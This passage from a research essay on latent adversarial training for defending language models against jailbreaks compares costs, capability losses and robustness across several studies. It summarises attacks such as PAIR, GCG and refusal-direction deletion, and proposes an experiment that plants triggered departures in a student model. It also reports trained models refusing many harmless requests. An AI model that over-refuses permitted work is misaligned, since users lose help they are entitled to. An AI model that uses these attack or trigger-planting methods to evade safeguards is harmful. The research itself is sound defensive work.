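Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, found a change in activations that explains why adversarial training commonly makes models refuse more harmless requests. Their adversary subtracts the activation pattern that normally accompanies refusal, rather than searching for a perturbation, and the model learns to refuse without that pattern. Before this training, requests that only sound harmful had activations similar to those of plainly harmless requests. Afterwards, their activations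 lay between those of harmless and harmful requests, and the model refused more of these requests that only sound harmful.

### What it costs

Perturbing internal states takes less compute than searching over text. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Personality Alignment* that this training takes 45 to 90 minutes, even with 150,000 benign examples and 4,500 harmful ones. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the adversary's search, at eight steps, accounts for about two thirds of the computing. For classifiers, they run the search on a trimmed copy of the model, apply the resulting perturbation to the full model, and train only a small correction to its activations. This saves about 30 percent of the computing per step, with a moderate loss of robustness.

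The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) applied targeted latent adversarial training to four models to compare it with their own defence. Their safety score, out of 100, is lower when a model's answers to jailbreak prompts are more harmful. The table also shows how well each model followed ordinary instructions and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

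| Model | Safety, before and after | Following instructions, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9, 91.3 | 65.7, 44.6 | 56.8, 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2, 99.3 | 81.1, 25.7 | 72.3, 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5, 99.8 | 84.5, 17.4 | 68.2, 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3, 79.5 | 80.2, 76.5 | 74.3, 72.7 |

The models that became safest also lost the most capability. Llama became almost perfectly safe by this measure but almost unable to follow instructions, while Qwen kept its abilities but gained much less safety. The Gemma models were also damaged, but their MMLU scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only that exam would miss the damage.

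Le and colleagues report similar losses. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 75 to 46 percent, and the share of harmless requests that Llama 2 handled properly fell from 78 to 13 percent. On a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, the method produced refusals 99.6 percent of the time.

These figures conflict with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, who measured small side effects. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, and the model still complied with 99.8 percent of benign requests. The later groups were all proposing their own defences and may have tuned the older method less carefully. But if the method works well only when its inventors tune it, it is hard to rely on for a new model.

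Le and colleagues' variant trains against the latent adversary with data that doesn't mention harm. The model learns to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", while the adversary tries to reverse its answers. On Llama 3, this training cut the success rate of GCG, the automated search for effective token strings, from 27 percent to zero, and mathematics scores fell by less than two points. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell only from 40 to 34 percent. If the Llama 3 result held generally, developers would not have to know which failure to train against.

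### Attackers that adapt

Several standard attacks adapt to the model they target. In PAIR, for example, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. *MixAT* (2025) ran seven kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR and GCG, against models trained with latent adversarial training, and counted a request as a failure if any attempt got a harmful answer. This is closer to a worst-case measure than each attack's average success rate.

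The share of requests open to at least one attack can be much higher than the success rate of any single attack. For one defended version of Llama 3, no single attack worked on more than 25 percent of requests, but 40 percent were open to at least one. That share was 67.5 percent for another defended version and 90 percent for the undefended model. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, one form of the training left 97.5 percent of requests open to at least one attack. Another form reduced this to 52.5 percent, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. The attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests only 40 test requests, so small differences mean little.

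*MixAT* attributes the remaining weakness to the relaxation. Perturbations around an ordinary request match no real tokens, and they may lie far from the states that a reworded request produces. The method therefore rewords the harmful request first and then perturbs the numerical representation of the new text. The adversary still searches states that no text can produce, but it starts from text that an attacker might write. On Zephyr, this left 15 percent of requests open to at least one attack.

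Yi and colleagues used a different automated attack, which builds a prompt by random search over tokens. The benefit of targeted latent adversarial training against this attack differed greatly between two sets of requests. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 92 percent of the time against the original Llama 3, 86 percent after untargeted latent adversarial training, and 13 percent after targeted. On the second set, it succeeded 76 percent of the time against the original and 67 percent against the same targeted model.

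None of these attacks exploits anything specific to latent adversarial training. Deleting the refusal direction, which requires the model's weights, comes closest to a tailored attack. The Go experiments suggest that an adversary trained at length against one of these models would do better than the general-purpose attacks.

### Where a teacher would come in

Almost nothing in these experiments plays the part of a trusted teacher. The training targets are labels, refusals or other fixed replies. In the version for Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues do use the original model as a reference, by adding the penalty

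$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the model in training, $B$ a set of harmless conversations and $\beta$ a weight. (The divergence could equally run the other way.) The training recipe in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has a similar term, with $\beta=0.5$, to preserve the model's usefulness.

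This is ordinary distillation, with an average over typical inputs and no adversary. It doesn't reliably preserve even average agreement on other tasks. The version of Zephyr that *MixAT* trained with a KL penalty kept its MMLU score within a point of the original's, but its score on easy school science questions fell from 81 to 50 percent. The training deliberately moves the model away from the original on harmful requests, but it also makes the model refuse some harmless requests that the original answers, which one-sided agreement permits and full agreement does not. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3 refused 10 percent of requests that only sounded harmful and the targeted version refused 44.6 percent, so on at least 34.6 percent of them the original answered and the trained model did not.

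An experiment on worst-case agreement would need a teacher $T$ separate from the student, and an adversary that increases their disagreement $d$. The obvious objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;d\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x),\;g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

but its target may be wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for a drug dose for an adult, and the adversary shifts the student's activations until they represent a child. The student then gives the child's dose. The objective punishes it for departing from the teacher's answer about the adult, and so teaches it to ignore evidence about age. Judging only whether the answer is acceptable doesn't fully solve this. If the prompt concerns a child and the adversary makes the student represent an adult, the resulting dose could be lethal for the patient in the prompt, although the student has reasoned correctly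 from the state it was in.

Engineers could show the teacher an altered image or invented text, but they cannot give it the student's perturbed state unless its layers match the student's. A latent adversary's finds would therefore serve better as leads than as proof of disagreement. Engineers could search for a real input that puts the student into a similar state, give that input to the teacher, and count a disagreement only if the two answers differ. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, they may be unable to find such an input and would have to judge the lead by other means, as with pseudo-inputs.

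The experiment would also need known disagreements between the student and the teacher. One team could distil a student and plant rare departures from the teacher in it, some with triggers that an input search could find and some without. A second team, which did not know the triggers, would choose the layers, the limit $\epsilon$ and the stopping point. The comparison methods, including input-level adversarial training and random perturbations, would get the same amount of compute.

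After training, the first team would check how many of the planted departures remained. It would then build new adversaries to search real inputs, with a stated amount of effort, for the largest disagreement between student and teacher. It would also run the latent adversary on a control student with no planted departures, to measure how often the adversary finds a failure that no input can cause.
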